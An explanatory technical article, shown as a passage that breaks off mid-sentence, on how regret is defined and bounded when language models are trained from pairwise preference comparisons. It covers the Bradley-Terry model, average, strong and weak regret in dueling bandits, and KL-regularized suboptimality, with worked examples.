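# Notions of regret in aligning language models from preference comparisons

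## Learning a policy from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a large language model on people's judgements of its answers. The first and longest stage of a model's training teaches it only to predict the next piece of text, so the result tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model with only the first stage of training named George W. Bush, then went on to write about governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. The model with the later stages of training named the president, gave his dates in office and stopped.

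In preference training, one of those later stages, people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then change the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that people find it easier to compare two answers than to give one answer an absolute score.

Comparisons cost money and many of the early answers are poor, so theorists study how much is lost before the model gets good. They call this loss regret. The term comes from the study of multi-armed bandits, a family of problems named after slot machines, in which a gambler's regret is the gap between what the best machine would have paid and what the gambler won. This definition is awkward to apply to comparisons because nobody observes a payout and every round involves two answers instead of one.

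### One round of the loop

Developers can collect all their comparisons before training starts or collect them during training. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these approaches offline and online RLHF. Regret applies mainly to online RLHF, because there an algorithm chooses what people see in each round.

Theorists treat the model as a policy $\pi$, a rule that gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. A language model fits this definition because it samples its responses. The policy in round $t$ is $\pi_t$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the model before preference training. It has usually already learned to answer questions by imitating example answers.

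Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a round in a form that most of the theory shares:

1. A prompt $x$ arrives.
2. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes a response $y$, and a second policy writes another response $y'$, the comparison partner.
3. A person reads both responses and labels one as preferred. Such a query is a duel.
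4. The algorithm adds the duel to its record of earlier duels and updates $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$.

After $T$ rounds the loop stops, and the developer releases a single policy, the deployed policy.

Researchers differ over where the comparison partner should come from. Zhang and colleagues take it from an older copy of the model, updated at fixed intervals, while Wu and colleagues take it from the reference policy throughout. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose both policies in every round, which is in effect self-play, in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*.

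In practice, labelers may mark their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, which developers then reduce to a winner and a loser for training, as Lambert describes. Language models now also supply many of the judgements. Data from a vendor tends to arrive in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks, and the data collection for Meta's Llama 2 model had 14 stages. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, criticise earlier methods for updating the model only a few times, on large batches, and built software that runs the loop fully online. For most training runs, the $T$ of the theorems therefore stands for something much coarser than one duel followed by one update.

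### Win probabilities and hidden rewards

Labels are noisy. Two people can pick different winners from the same pair, so the theory assigns each pair of responses a win probability. The general preference model allows any win probabilities at all, as long as the two sides of a duel add up:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') + P(y' \text{ beats } y) = 1.$$

Most work on RLHF assumes something stronger, the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of $y$ is $e^{r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the response's reward, the rule becomes

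$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1. Because the win probabilities depend only on these differences, adding the same constant to every reward leaves them unchanged, as Lambert notes. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether a set of answers is uniformly excellent or uniformly bad, however many are collected. Developers estimate the rewards by finding the values that make the recorded labels most probable.

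A small example makes the later definitions easier to compare. Suppose there is one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C:

| Response | Hidden reward | Probability under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.6 |

Before preference training, the model usually writes the worst response and seldom writes the best. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with probability $\sigma(2-1) = 0.731$. B beats C with the same probability, because the difference in reward is again 1, and A beats C with probability $\sigma(2-0) = 0.881$.

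Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first two of these probabilities determine the third. The odds of A over B and of B over C are each $e$ to 1, about 2.7, so the odds of A over C must be their product, about 7.4 to 1, which gives the probability 0.881. Real labelers might prefer A to C only 60% of the time, perhaps because A and C differ in ways that are hard to weigh against each other. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, the general preference model can represent that 60% together with the first two probabilities.

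Cycles are a more drastic failure. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the older theory of learning from duels, gives a case with three options in which each option beats one of the others 60% of the time and loses to the remaining one 60% of the time. No hidden reward can produce this, because each option would need a higher reward than the one it beats, and so a higher reward than itself. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found such cycles in human preference data.

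*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that averaged preferences can also form cycles when every labeler is consistent. If three equal groups of labelers rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of the labelers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A developer who pools labels from many people should therefore treat a single hidden reward as a convenient approximation, though Lambert judges that it often works well.

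### Distance from the reference policy

Developers rarely care only about reward. The estimated reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and Lambert notes that a model trained too hard to maximize it can repeat itself, switch languages, or write plausible mathematics with badly wrong answers. The usual remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from the reference policy.

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has drifted from another. For a single prompt it is

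$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},$$

with natural logarithms here and below. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows when $\pi$ puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference policy rarely writes. In the example, a policy that always writes C has a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.6) = 0.51$ from the reference. A policy that always writes A has a divergence of $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$. The best response is thus also the most expensive one to commit to, and how much that matters depends on $\beta$, the weight that the developer gives the penalty. Some papers write $\eta = 1/\beta$ instead, so a large $\eta$ means a weak penalty.

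### What a regret adds up

Each round $t$ contributes a shortfall $\Delta_t$, the gap between the best achievable outcome and the actual one, and the regret is the total:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t.$$

Notions of regret in the literature differ mainly in whose shortfall $\Delta_t$ measures. Liu and colleagues use the shortfall of the two responses shown to the labeler, so a round adds no regret only if both responses are as good as the best one. Wu and colleagues sum the shortfalls of the policy $\pi_t$, which reflect how well the model would do on average if it answered alone, and leave out the comparison partner. Simple regret measures only the shortfall of the deployed policy and ignores everything that happened during learning.

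These quantities can differ widely. When the model in the example is still the reference policy, its average reward is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.5$, which is 1.5 below that of the best response, ignoring the KL penalty. If both responses shown in a round are A, they have no shortfall, but the policy's is still 1.5, and the comparison gives no information because A is equally likely to win or lose against itself. If the policy later always writes A, and the algorithm shows A beside C to check how good C is, the policy has no shortfall but C is 2 below the best response. If a developer keeps the reference policy for 1,000 rounds of testing and then releases a policy that always writes A, the regret over the policies held is 1,500 and the shortfall of the deployed policy is zero.

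Lee and colleagues argue that only the policy that will be deployed ultimately matters, and that the second policy is there to collect information. This is a good reason to leave the second policy out of the sum, but it does not fully justify summing over the policies of all $T$ rounds, since a developer will release only one.

How fast the total grows with $T$ shows whether an algorithm is learning. If the policy never improves, the shortfall stays the same and regret grows in proportion to $T$. Bengs and colleagues reserve the term "no-regret" for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than that, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Two rates dominate the literature, $\sqrt{T}$ and $\log T$:

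| Rounds $T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ | Average per round | $\log T$ | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 9.2 | 0.0009 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 13.8 | 0.00001 |

The table leaves out constants, which can matter more than the rate. Interleaved Filtering, an early algorithm in the survey by Bengs and colleagues, has regret on the order of $K \log T$ divided by the smallest margin by which the best of $K$ options beats another. The margin is the win probability minus one half. For the three responses above, the smallest margin is 0.231, and the formula gives about 120 after 10,000 rounds. If A beat B only 51% of the time, it would give about 2,800. Bounds that grow as $\sqrt{T}$ usually do not depend on the margin, so they describe the worst case.

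The KL penalty also changes how fast regret grows. Wu and colleagues prove a regret of order $\log T$ for a loop with the penalty, whereas the classical lower bound without one is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Their bound includes a factor of $e^{\eta}$, which is 148 at $\eta = 5$, so it is not very informative when the penalty is weak. Lee and colleagues saw a similar switch in simulations of 10,000 rounds, where regret followed a $\log T$ curve at $\eta = 0.01$ and a $\sqrt{T}$ curve at $\eta = 1000$. Regret in these results includes the penalty, so the $\log T$ rate applies to learning the best policy that stays near the reference, which need not be the policy with the highest reward.

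The choice of regret also affects which duels take place. Two independent draws from the reference policy in the example give the same response 46% of the time, and such a duel provides no information. A appears in only 19% of duels, so an algorithm that samples from its starting model will be slow to find out that A is best. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains why very lopsided duels are also a problem. When the gap in reward is large, the sigmoid is nearly flat, so a small error in an estimated win probability can correspond to a large error in the estimated reward.

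Two questions remain. Which notion of regret fits the goal of deploying one good policy? And which pair of responses will an algorithm show people if it is designed to keep that regret small?

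## Average, strong and weak regret: charging the two responses shown

The oldest notions of regret for comparisons come from research on web search and depend only on the two responses in each duel. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) considers a search engine that mixes the results of two ranking methods on one page and infers from the clicks which method the user prefers. Including a poor method makes the page worse for the user while the engine learns. The paper therefore defines regret as the sum, over all duels, of the margins by which the best method would beat each of the two methods used.

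In the same year, Yue, Broder and colleagues named this sum strong regret in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*. They also defined weak regret, which counts only the better of the two methods. Later papers usually cite the 2012 journal version.

### The three formulas

Let $y^*$ be the best response to a prompt, and let $s(y) = r(y^*) - r(y)$ be the shortfall of a response $y$ in reward. If a round shows the responses $y_t$ and $y_t'$, its regret is

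$$\text{average: } \frac{s(y_t)+s(y_t')}{2}, \qquad \text{strong: } \max\{s(y_t), s(y_t')\}, \qquad \text{weak: } \min\{s(y_t), s(y_t')\}.$$

The win-probability form uses the same three formulas but defines the shortfall as the margin $m(y) = P(y^* \text{ beats } y) - \tfrac12$, which requires a best response $y^*$ but no hidden reward. Yue and colleagues interpret this regret as the share of users, beyond one half, who would prefer the best response to an alternative. For average regret, the alternative is a random one of the two responses shown, and for weak regret, it is the better of the two.

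For the three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the six possible duels have these regrets:

| Duel | Average (reward) | Strong (reward) | Weak (reward) | Average (margin) | Strong (margin) | Weak (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.231 | 0 |
| A, C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.190 | 0.381 | 0 |
| B, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
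| B, C | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.306 | 0.381 | 0.231 |
| C, C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 |

The duels (A, C) and (B, B) both have an average regret of 1, although (A, C) pairs the best answer with the worst and (B, B) shows the middle answer twice. Weak regret is lower for (A, C), at 0 versus 1, while strong regret is lower for (B, B), at 1 versus 2.

In the win-probability form, the tie in average regret disappears, and (A, C) has slightly lower regret. The sigmoid flattens as the difference in reward grows, so C has twice B's shortfall in reward but only 1.65 times its margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4, so a margin is at most a quarter of the shortfall in reward. If no shortfall exceeds 2, a margin is also at least 0.19 times the shortfall, so regret grows at the same rate in $T$ in both forms. The constants matter more when rewards are spread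 more widely. With shortfalls of up to 10, the lower factor drops to 0.05.

The sensible formula depends on who sees the pair. Weak regret suits a food-delivery app that recommends two restaurants, because the customer only needs one of them to be their favorite. On a page of mixed search results, a bad ranking method spoils part of the page even if the other method is perfect, so both should count. A chat product that shows a user two answers side by side lies somewhere between, depending on how much reading the worse one burdens the user. None of the formulas fits paid labelers well, because they earn the same fee for every duel and lose nothing by reading a bad answer.

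### What authors mean by "strong"

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret* (Chen and Frazier, 2017) and *On Weak Regret Analysis for Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Carpentier and colleagues, 2024) both prove results about strong regret, but each defines it differently from the other and from the survey by Bengs and colleagues.

| Source | "Strong" regret of a duel | "Weak" regret of a duel |
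|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Sum of the two margins | Smaller margin |
| Bengs and colleagues, survey | Larger margin (the mean is "average") | Smaller margin |
| Chen and Frazier, main results | 1 unless both responses are the best | 1 unless at least one is the best |
| Chen and Frazier, reward version | Mean shortfall in reward | Smaller shortfall in reward |
| Saad and colleagues | Mean margin | Smaller margin |

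The survey contains a warning that some works call the mean "strong" because it, too, is zero only when both responses are the best one.

Confusing average regret with strong regret does not change growth rates. The larger of two shortfalls is at least their mean and at most their sum, which is twice the mean, so a bound on either notion gives a bound on the other within a factor of two. A bound on weak regret gives no such bound on the other two, since for (A, C) weak regret is zero while average regret is 1 and strong regret is 2.

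The yes-or-no version needs more care because it counts (B, B) and (C, C) alike. Multiplying a yes-or-no bound by the largest possible shortfall, which is 2 in the example, gives a reward bound. Converting a reward bound to a yes-or-no bound requires dividing by the smallest shortfall of any response that is not the best, which can be tiny.

### A free duel that teaches nothing

A duel between two identical responses gives an algorithm no information, because its label is a coin flip. The theory still permits such duels because, as the survey explains, an algorithm that shows A twice has committed itself to A, much as a developer commits to a model by releasing it.

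Under average or strong regret, (A, A) is also the only duel with zero regret. Every duel that could provide information has an average regret of at least 0.5, even when one response is A. An algorithm with low average regret must therefore shrink the share of such duels towards zero.

Interleaved Filter, the algorithm by Yue and colleagues, makes the transition in one step. It keeps one candidate and duels it against each remaining response in turn. It discards a response once the evidence against it is strong enough, and if a response clearly beats the candidate, that response becomes the new candidate. When only one is left, the algorithm duels it against itself until round $T$. A wrong choice at that point could add regret proportional to $T$, so the probability of one must be about $1/T$. For a single pair, reaching that confidence takes a number of duels on the order of $\log T$ divided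 by the square of the margin.

In the example, suppose A is the candidate from the start and $T$ is 10,000. With the confidence intervals that Yue and colleagues use, it takes roughly 214 duels to separate A from B and 79 to separate A from C. These duels add about 185 to the average regret. The remaining 9,700 or so labels are coin flips, and no sensible developer would pay for them. If $T$ is a million, the same two tests need about 300 and 110 duels, and the regret rises to about 260, because the algorithm requires a higher confidence level before it ends a test.

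Yue and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve regret of a lower order than Interleaved Filter's, which is $K \log T$ divided by the smallest margin of the best option. Their proof requires every duel that includes an option other than the best to add to regret, so it applies to average and strong regret but not to weak regret, which is zero when either option is the best. Their upper bound for Interleaved Filter was the same for weak regret, so for some years weak regret seemed no easier to minimize.

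It is easier because of the free slot. Once A is in the pair, weak regret is zero whatever stands beside it, so an algorithm can keep its current favorite in one slot and use the other to test challengers for as long as it likes. If the favorite really is the best, the testing is free, and if it is not, the testing will expose the mistake. (Small weak regret does not by itself guarantee a good final choice, since a program that always showed A beside C and ignored the labels would have none at all.)

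### Winner Stays

Chen and Frazier turned this idea into an algorithm called Winner Stays. Each response's score is its wins minus its losses. In every round, the algorithm duels the two responses with the highest scores, breaking ties in favor of responses from the previous duel. It uses no confidence intervals and does not need to know $T$.

One possible run on the three responses looks like this. The last two columns give the regret in reward.

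| Duel | Pair | Winner | Scores of A, B, C afterwards | Weak regret | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C | C | 0, −1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | C, A | A | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | A, C | A | 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | A, C | C | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | A, C | A | 2, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | A, C | A | 3, −1, −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | A, B | A | 4, −2, −2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first pair is random, and here C, the worst response, happens to win. C then duels A, which has not yet played, until one of them has a score of 2 and the other −1, which happens after duel 3. Every response has now played, which completes what Chen and Frazier call a round. The second round begins with A at 2 and the others at −1, and ends after duel 7 with A at 4 and the others at −2. After $\ell$ rounds with $N$ responses, the leader always has a score of $(N-1)\ell$ and the others have $-\ell$.

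This growing lead protects the best response. When B meets A in the second round, B must win five more duels than it loses before A extends its lead by one. Under the Bradley-Terry model the chance of this is below $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. In the third round B meets A first and needs a surplus of seven, which has a chance below 0.1%. If a worse response does overtake A, the expected number of duels for which it holds the lead grows linearly with the number of rounds. The chance of an upset shrinks geometrically, so the expected regret from upsets, summed over infinitely many rounds, is finite.

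Chen and Frazier prove that the expected number of duels without the best response is at most

$$\frac{N}{(2p-1)^2} + \frac{pN^2}{(2p-1)^3},$$

where $p$ is the smallest win probability above one half among all pairs. There is no $T$ in the formula. For the three responses $p$ is 0.731, and the bound is about 81 duels, whether the algorithm runs for a thousand rounds or a billion. When the responses have a consistent order from best to worst, a second bound grows only as $N \log N$, but it contains the sixth power of $2p-1$. For three responses it comes to about 519, much worse than the general bound.

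The first bound is very sensitive to the margins. If A beat B only 51% of the time, it would be about 580,000 duels, which is too large to be informative for a run of 10,000. Since $p$ covers all pairs, a near-tie between two bad responses raises the bound just as much as a near-tie at the top.

Winner Stays is a poor choice under average regret because it never shows a response against itself. In the example, every duel therefore adds at least 0.5. The seven duels above have a weak regret of 1 and an average regret of 7. Chen and Frazier's variant for strong regret adds stretches of self-duels. After the $\ell$-th round, it shows the current leader against itself for about $b^\ell$ duels, with $b > 1$, and ignores the labels. The leader is wrong with probability at most $((1-p)/p)^\ell$, so if $b < p/(1-p)$, each stretch includes on average less than one duel with a wrong leader. About $\log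 T$ stretches fit into $T$ duels, and each round of testing between them adds a bounded amount of regret, so the total regret is of order $N^2 + N\log T$. This matches the lower bound in terms of $T$.

In simulations with 50 options, each beating every lower-ranked one 80% of the time, Winner Stays found the best option after about 500 duels, and its weak regret then stopped growing. Relative Upper Confidence Bound, an algorithm designed for strong regret, was still accumulating weak regret almost linearly over the same period. Chen and Frazier remark that many such algorithms need about 10,000 duels on 50 options before their regret grows only logarithmically.

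However, this test is easy, because the best option beats the runner-up by as wide a margin as it beats the worst. No hidden reward could produce this pattern under the Bradley-Terry model, where if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C 94% of the time. In a more realistic test, Chen and Frazier used Yelp reviews to estimate how 49 users would rate 100 Las Vegas restaurants, then simulated the users' choices. Winner Stays again found the favorite after about 500 duels.

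### Why a constant bound and a √T bound are both true

The results so far concern one fixed set of responses, as if every round had the same prompt. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) lets the context change from round to round. Each response has a list of $d$ numbers that describe it in the current context, and its reward is a weighted sum of these numbers. The algorithm must learn the $d$ weights. It learns from each label only through the difference between the two lists, so the estimate doesn't change when the two responses are identical.

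"Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models" proves that for any algorithm there is a contextual dueling bandit problem on which its expected weak regret is at least of order $\sqrt{dT}$. Earlier work had established the same order for average regret. The paper's algorithm, CoLSTIM, has an average regret of order $\sqrt{dT}\log T$, which also bounds its weak regret because weak regret never exceeds average regret. In the worst case, then, an algorithm that aims only at weak regret can improve on one that aims at average regret by little more than a factor of $\log T$.

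This lower bound is consistent with Chen and Frazier's constant bound, which holds for a fixed problem, with fixed margins, as $T$ grows. In the lower bound, $T$ is fixed first, and the problem can then be chosen to be as hard as possible for that $T$.

Saad and colleagues consider problems in which the best of $K$ responses beats every other by the same margin $\Delta$ and no other pair has a larger margin. They show that once $T$ is above the order of $K/\Delta^2$, any algorithm has a weak regret of at least order $K/\Delta$ on some of these problems. This is because judging each of the $K$ responses takes about $1/\Delta^2$ duels, and each duel without the best response adds about $\Delta$ to the regret.

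With 50 responses and a margin of 0.3, $K/\Delta$ is about 167 for every large $T$, leaving out constants. If the margin instead shrinks as $T$ grows, with $\Delta = \sqrt{K/T}$, the responses are only just distinguishable by the end of the run, and $K/\Delta$ equals $\sqrt{KT}$. That is about 707 for 10,000 rounds and 7,071 for a million. The square root appears because, for each $T$, the worst problem is one that takes the whole run to solve.

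Changing contexts add a further difficulty for language models. The best answer to one prompt usually does not answer the next, so there is no fixed winner to keep in the first slot, and some prompts have several answers that are almost equally good. For these reasons, constant weak regret probably does not carry over to language models. They also have far too many possible responses for a bound that grows with $K$ to be useful, so the bound in terms of $d$ is more relevant.

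### When weak regret is easier still

For fixed problems, Saad and colleagues give an algorithm, WR-TINF, whose weak regret is of order $K/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which the best response beats another. This matches their lower bound. The earlier guarantee for Winner Stays had $K^2$ in place of $K$, and it got worse whenever any two responses were close.

WR-TINF maintains a probability for each response, higher for those that have done well. Before each duel it makes two trial draws. If they differ, it draws the pair to compare from the same probabilities. If they match, a sign that the probabilities have become concentrated, it draws one response as usual and the other from a flatter distribution, in which each probability is raised to the power 2/3 and then rescaled. For example, probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become roughly 0.79, 0.17 and 0.04. The second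 draw is then about four times as likely to pick the least probable response, while the first still usually picks the most probable one.

Some problems also allow weak regret below $K/\Delta$. Suppose the best of 100 responses beats each of the others by a margin of only 0.01, but each of the others loses to some mediocre rival by 0.4. Confirming directly that the best response beats the others takes many comparisons, but far fewer are needed to rule out each of the others by comparing it with its rival. A second algorithm by Saad and colleagues, WR-EXP3-IX, uses this approach. It holds one response fixed, looks for the opponent that beats it most reliably, and moves to another response once the fixed one has clearly lost. No opponent beats the best response, so the algorithm eventually keeps it fixed and incurs no further weak regret. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed bound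 on weak regret for these 100 responses is 625, compared with 10,000 for WR-TINF.

This shortcut to weak regret below $K/\Delta$ is not available if a hidden reward explains the preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the response with the highest reward beats every other response with at least as high a probability as any rival does, so the situation in the example cannot arise.

In the experiments by Saad and colleagues, Winner Stays did well with 30 options and a clear ranking, but WR-TINF outperformed it with 400 options and no consistent order. Winner Stays was also erratic, because in a few runs the best option lost an early match and waited a very long time for its next turn. With 150 options, the strong regret of both Winner Stays and WR-EXP3-IX grew linearly, since neither ever pairs an option with itself. WR-TINF occasionally does, and its strong regret remained competitive.

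### One search, two ways to use the winner

Minimizing either average or weak regret requires finding the best response, but the two differ in what an algorithm should do after that. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) therefore uses a single search stage to find the likely best response, then continues in one of two ways, depending on which regret is being minimized.

The search is a tournament. With eight responses, it starts with any one as champion and splits the other seven into groups of one, two and four. The responses in each group compete in a knockout contest, and the winner meets the current champion. Each match repeats the same duel until one response's win rate is clearly above or below one half. Eight responses require seven matches, and $N$ responses require $N-1$. With high probability, the best response wins its group and then beats every champion or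 challenger it meets. Matches between two other responses can go either way without affecting the result, so the method works even if those responses beat one another in a cycle.

For weak regret, the algorithm then keeps the champion in every duel and repeatedly checks it against all the others, requiring stronger evidence each time. Total weak regret is finite and proportional to $N$. For strong regret, the algorithm instead duels the champion against itself. If the number of rounds $T$ is known in advance, the algorithm first searches until the chance of a wrong champion is about $1/T$, and the regret is of order $N\log T$. If $T$ is unknown, it alternates between new searches and increasingly long stretches of self-duels.

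Wang and Ding tested both versions on 256 options with cyclic preferences below the top. Over 50,000 duels, the weak regret of their method stopped growing once the search ended and finished below that of Winner Stays and both algorithms by Saad and colleagues. Over 100,000 duels, the version given $T$ had the lowest strong regret of the methods compared.

The search does poorly when two mediocre responses are closely matched, because it cannot detect that both are mediocre and will use thousands of duels to decide which is slightly better. With the margin of the best option held at 0.30, the cost of the search grew about 4.6-fold each time the smallest margin anywhere was halved, and at 0.05 the search no longer finished within a million duels. WR-TINF, whose guarantee depends only on the margins of the best option, did better once the smallest margin was 0.20 or less. If a developer knows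 a lower limit on the best option's margin, the search can cut the pointless matches short. That limit is hard to know for language models, because a model will readily produce many near-identical mediocre answers and nobody knows in advance by how much the best one wins.

### A best response has to exist

All three formulas measure the distance to $y^*$, so they are defined only if $y^*$ exists. It is usually required to be a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other in more than half of their duels. A hidden reward guarantees a Condorcet winner as long as a single response has the highest reward, but one can also exist without a hidden reward. Chen and Frazier's $N^2$ bound and the results by Saad and colleagues and by Wang and Ding all hold even when the other responses form cycles among themselves. If a cycle includes the top responses, there is no $y^*$, and regret has to be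 measured another way, such as by the duality gap.

The formulas also have no term for the reference policy. In the example, an algorithm reaches zero average regret only if it shows A in both slots every time. But if the KL penalty is heavy enough, the best policy still writes B and C fairly often. That policy would add regret in most rounds under any of the three notions, even though it is the one the developer wants.

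## KL-regularized suboptimality: charging the policy and its distance from the reference

If a developer penalizes the model for leaving the reference policy, the measure of progress should include that penalty. For a single prompt, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

its average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. With many prompts, $J$ is the average of this quantity over the prompts. If $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest score, the KL-regularized suboptimality of $\pi$ is $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$. The regret of a run is the sum of this gap over the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, without the comparison partners.

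### The best policy and the distance to it

The best policy has a simple formula. Multiply the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$, and substitute that into $J$. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

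$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. So $J$ is largest at $\pi = \pi^*$, where it equals $\beta \log Z$, and the suboptimality of any other policy is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

In the running example, with rewards 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, setting $\beta = 1$ multiplies the reference probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 by $e^2$, $e$ and 1. After rescaling, the regularized optimal policy writes A 34% of the time, B 38% and C 28%, for an average reward of 1.06. A policy that always writes A has the highest possible reward, but its suboptimality is $-\log 0.343 = 1.07$, which is higher than the untrained reference policy's 0.27.

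| $\beta$ | Optimal probabilities of A, B, C | Reward of the optimum | Suboptimality of always writing A | Suboptimality of the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.44 | 0.76 | 3.23 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.34, 0.38, 0.28 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.66, 0.27, 0.07 | 1.59 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999, 0.0001, 0.0000 | 2.00 | 0.00001 | 1.27 |

The policy that always writes A scores better than the reference policy only when $\beta$ is below about 0.65. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy almost always writes A. Since $\beta$ changes both the optimal policy and the score, regrets measured at different values of $\beta$ are not comparable.

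### Why errors in the reward cost so little

An algorithm has only an estimate $\hat r$ of the reward, and it can use the policy $\hat\pi$ that would be optimal if the estimate were right. Write $\delta = \hat r - r$ for the error. Then $\hat\pi$ is $\pi^*$ with each probability multiplied by $e^{\delta(y)/\beta}$ and rescaled. Putting this into the identity above gives the exact loss, and expanding it for errors that are small compared with $\beta$ gives

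$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\delta] - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi^*}(\delta)}{2\beta}.$$

The first-order part of both middle terms is the average error under $\pi^*$. These parts cancel, leaving only the variance, which is quadratic in the error. In the example at $\beta = 1$, overestimating the reward of A by 0.1 gives a suboptimality of 0.0011, and overestimating it by 0.2 gives 0.0047, about four times as much. An error that is the same for every response has no variance and causes no suboptimality, so it doesn't matter that comparisons cannot reveal it.

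Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a version that holds for errors of any size. The loss is at most $1/\beta$ times the average of $\delta^2$ over responses from the optimal policy for some mixture of $\hat r$ and $r$.

Without a penalty, the loss can grow linearly with the error in the estimated rewards. If each estimate is off by at most $e$, the response with the highest estimated reward can be up to $2e$ worse than the best one, and so can a policy that always writes it. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier analyses of the penalized problem also summed the errors instead of their squares, and so obtained the same rate as without a penalty.

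The difference matters because the error in an estimate typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ comparisons. A linear loss shrinks at the same rate, while a quadratic loss shrinks as $1/(\beta n)$. Reaching a suboptimality of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the linear case and $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ in the quadratic case. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$, that is 10,000 comparisons versus 100, ignoring constants. Summed over $T$ rounds, the linear loss grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and the quadratic loss as $\log T / \beta$.

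The penalty also makes it less important to distinguish two almost equally good responses. Under average regret, an algorithm has to find the better one, which takes more duels the closer they are. The penalized optimum multiplies their reference probabilities by almost the same factor, so confusing them adds almost no suboptimality.

### What any algorithm must pay

Zhao and colleagues turn the quadratic loss into a guarantee for preference data under the Bradley-Terry model. Their algorithm collects labels in only two batches:

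1. It gathers comparisons of responses from the reference policy, estimates the reward, and computes the optimal policy for that estimate.
2. It gathers more comparisons with responses from this intermediate policy, estimates the reward again from both batches together, and outputs the optimal policy for the new estimate.

The required batch sizes are of order

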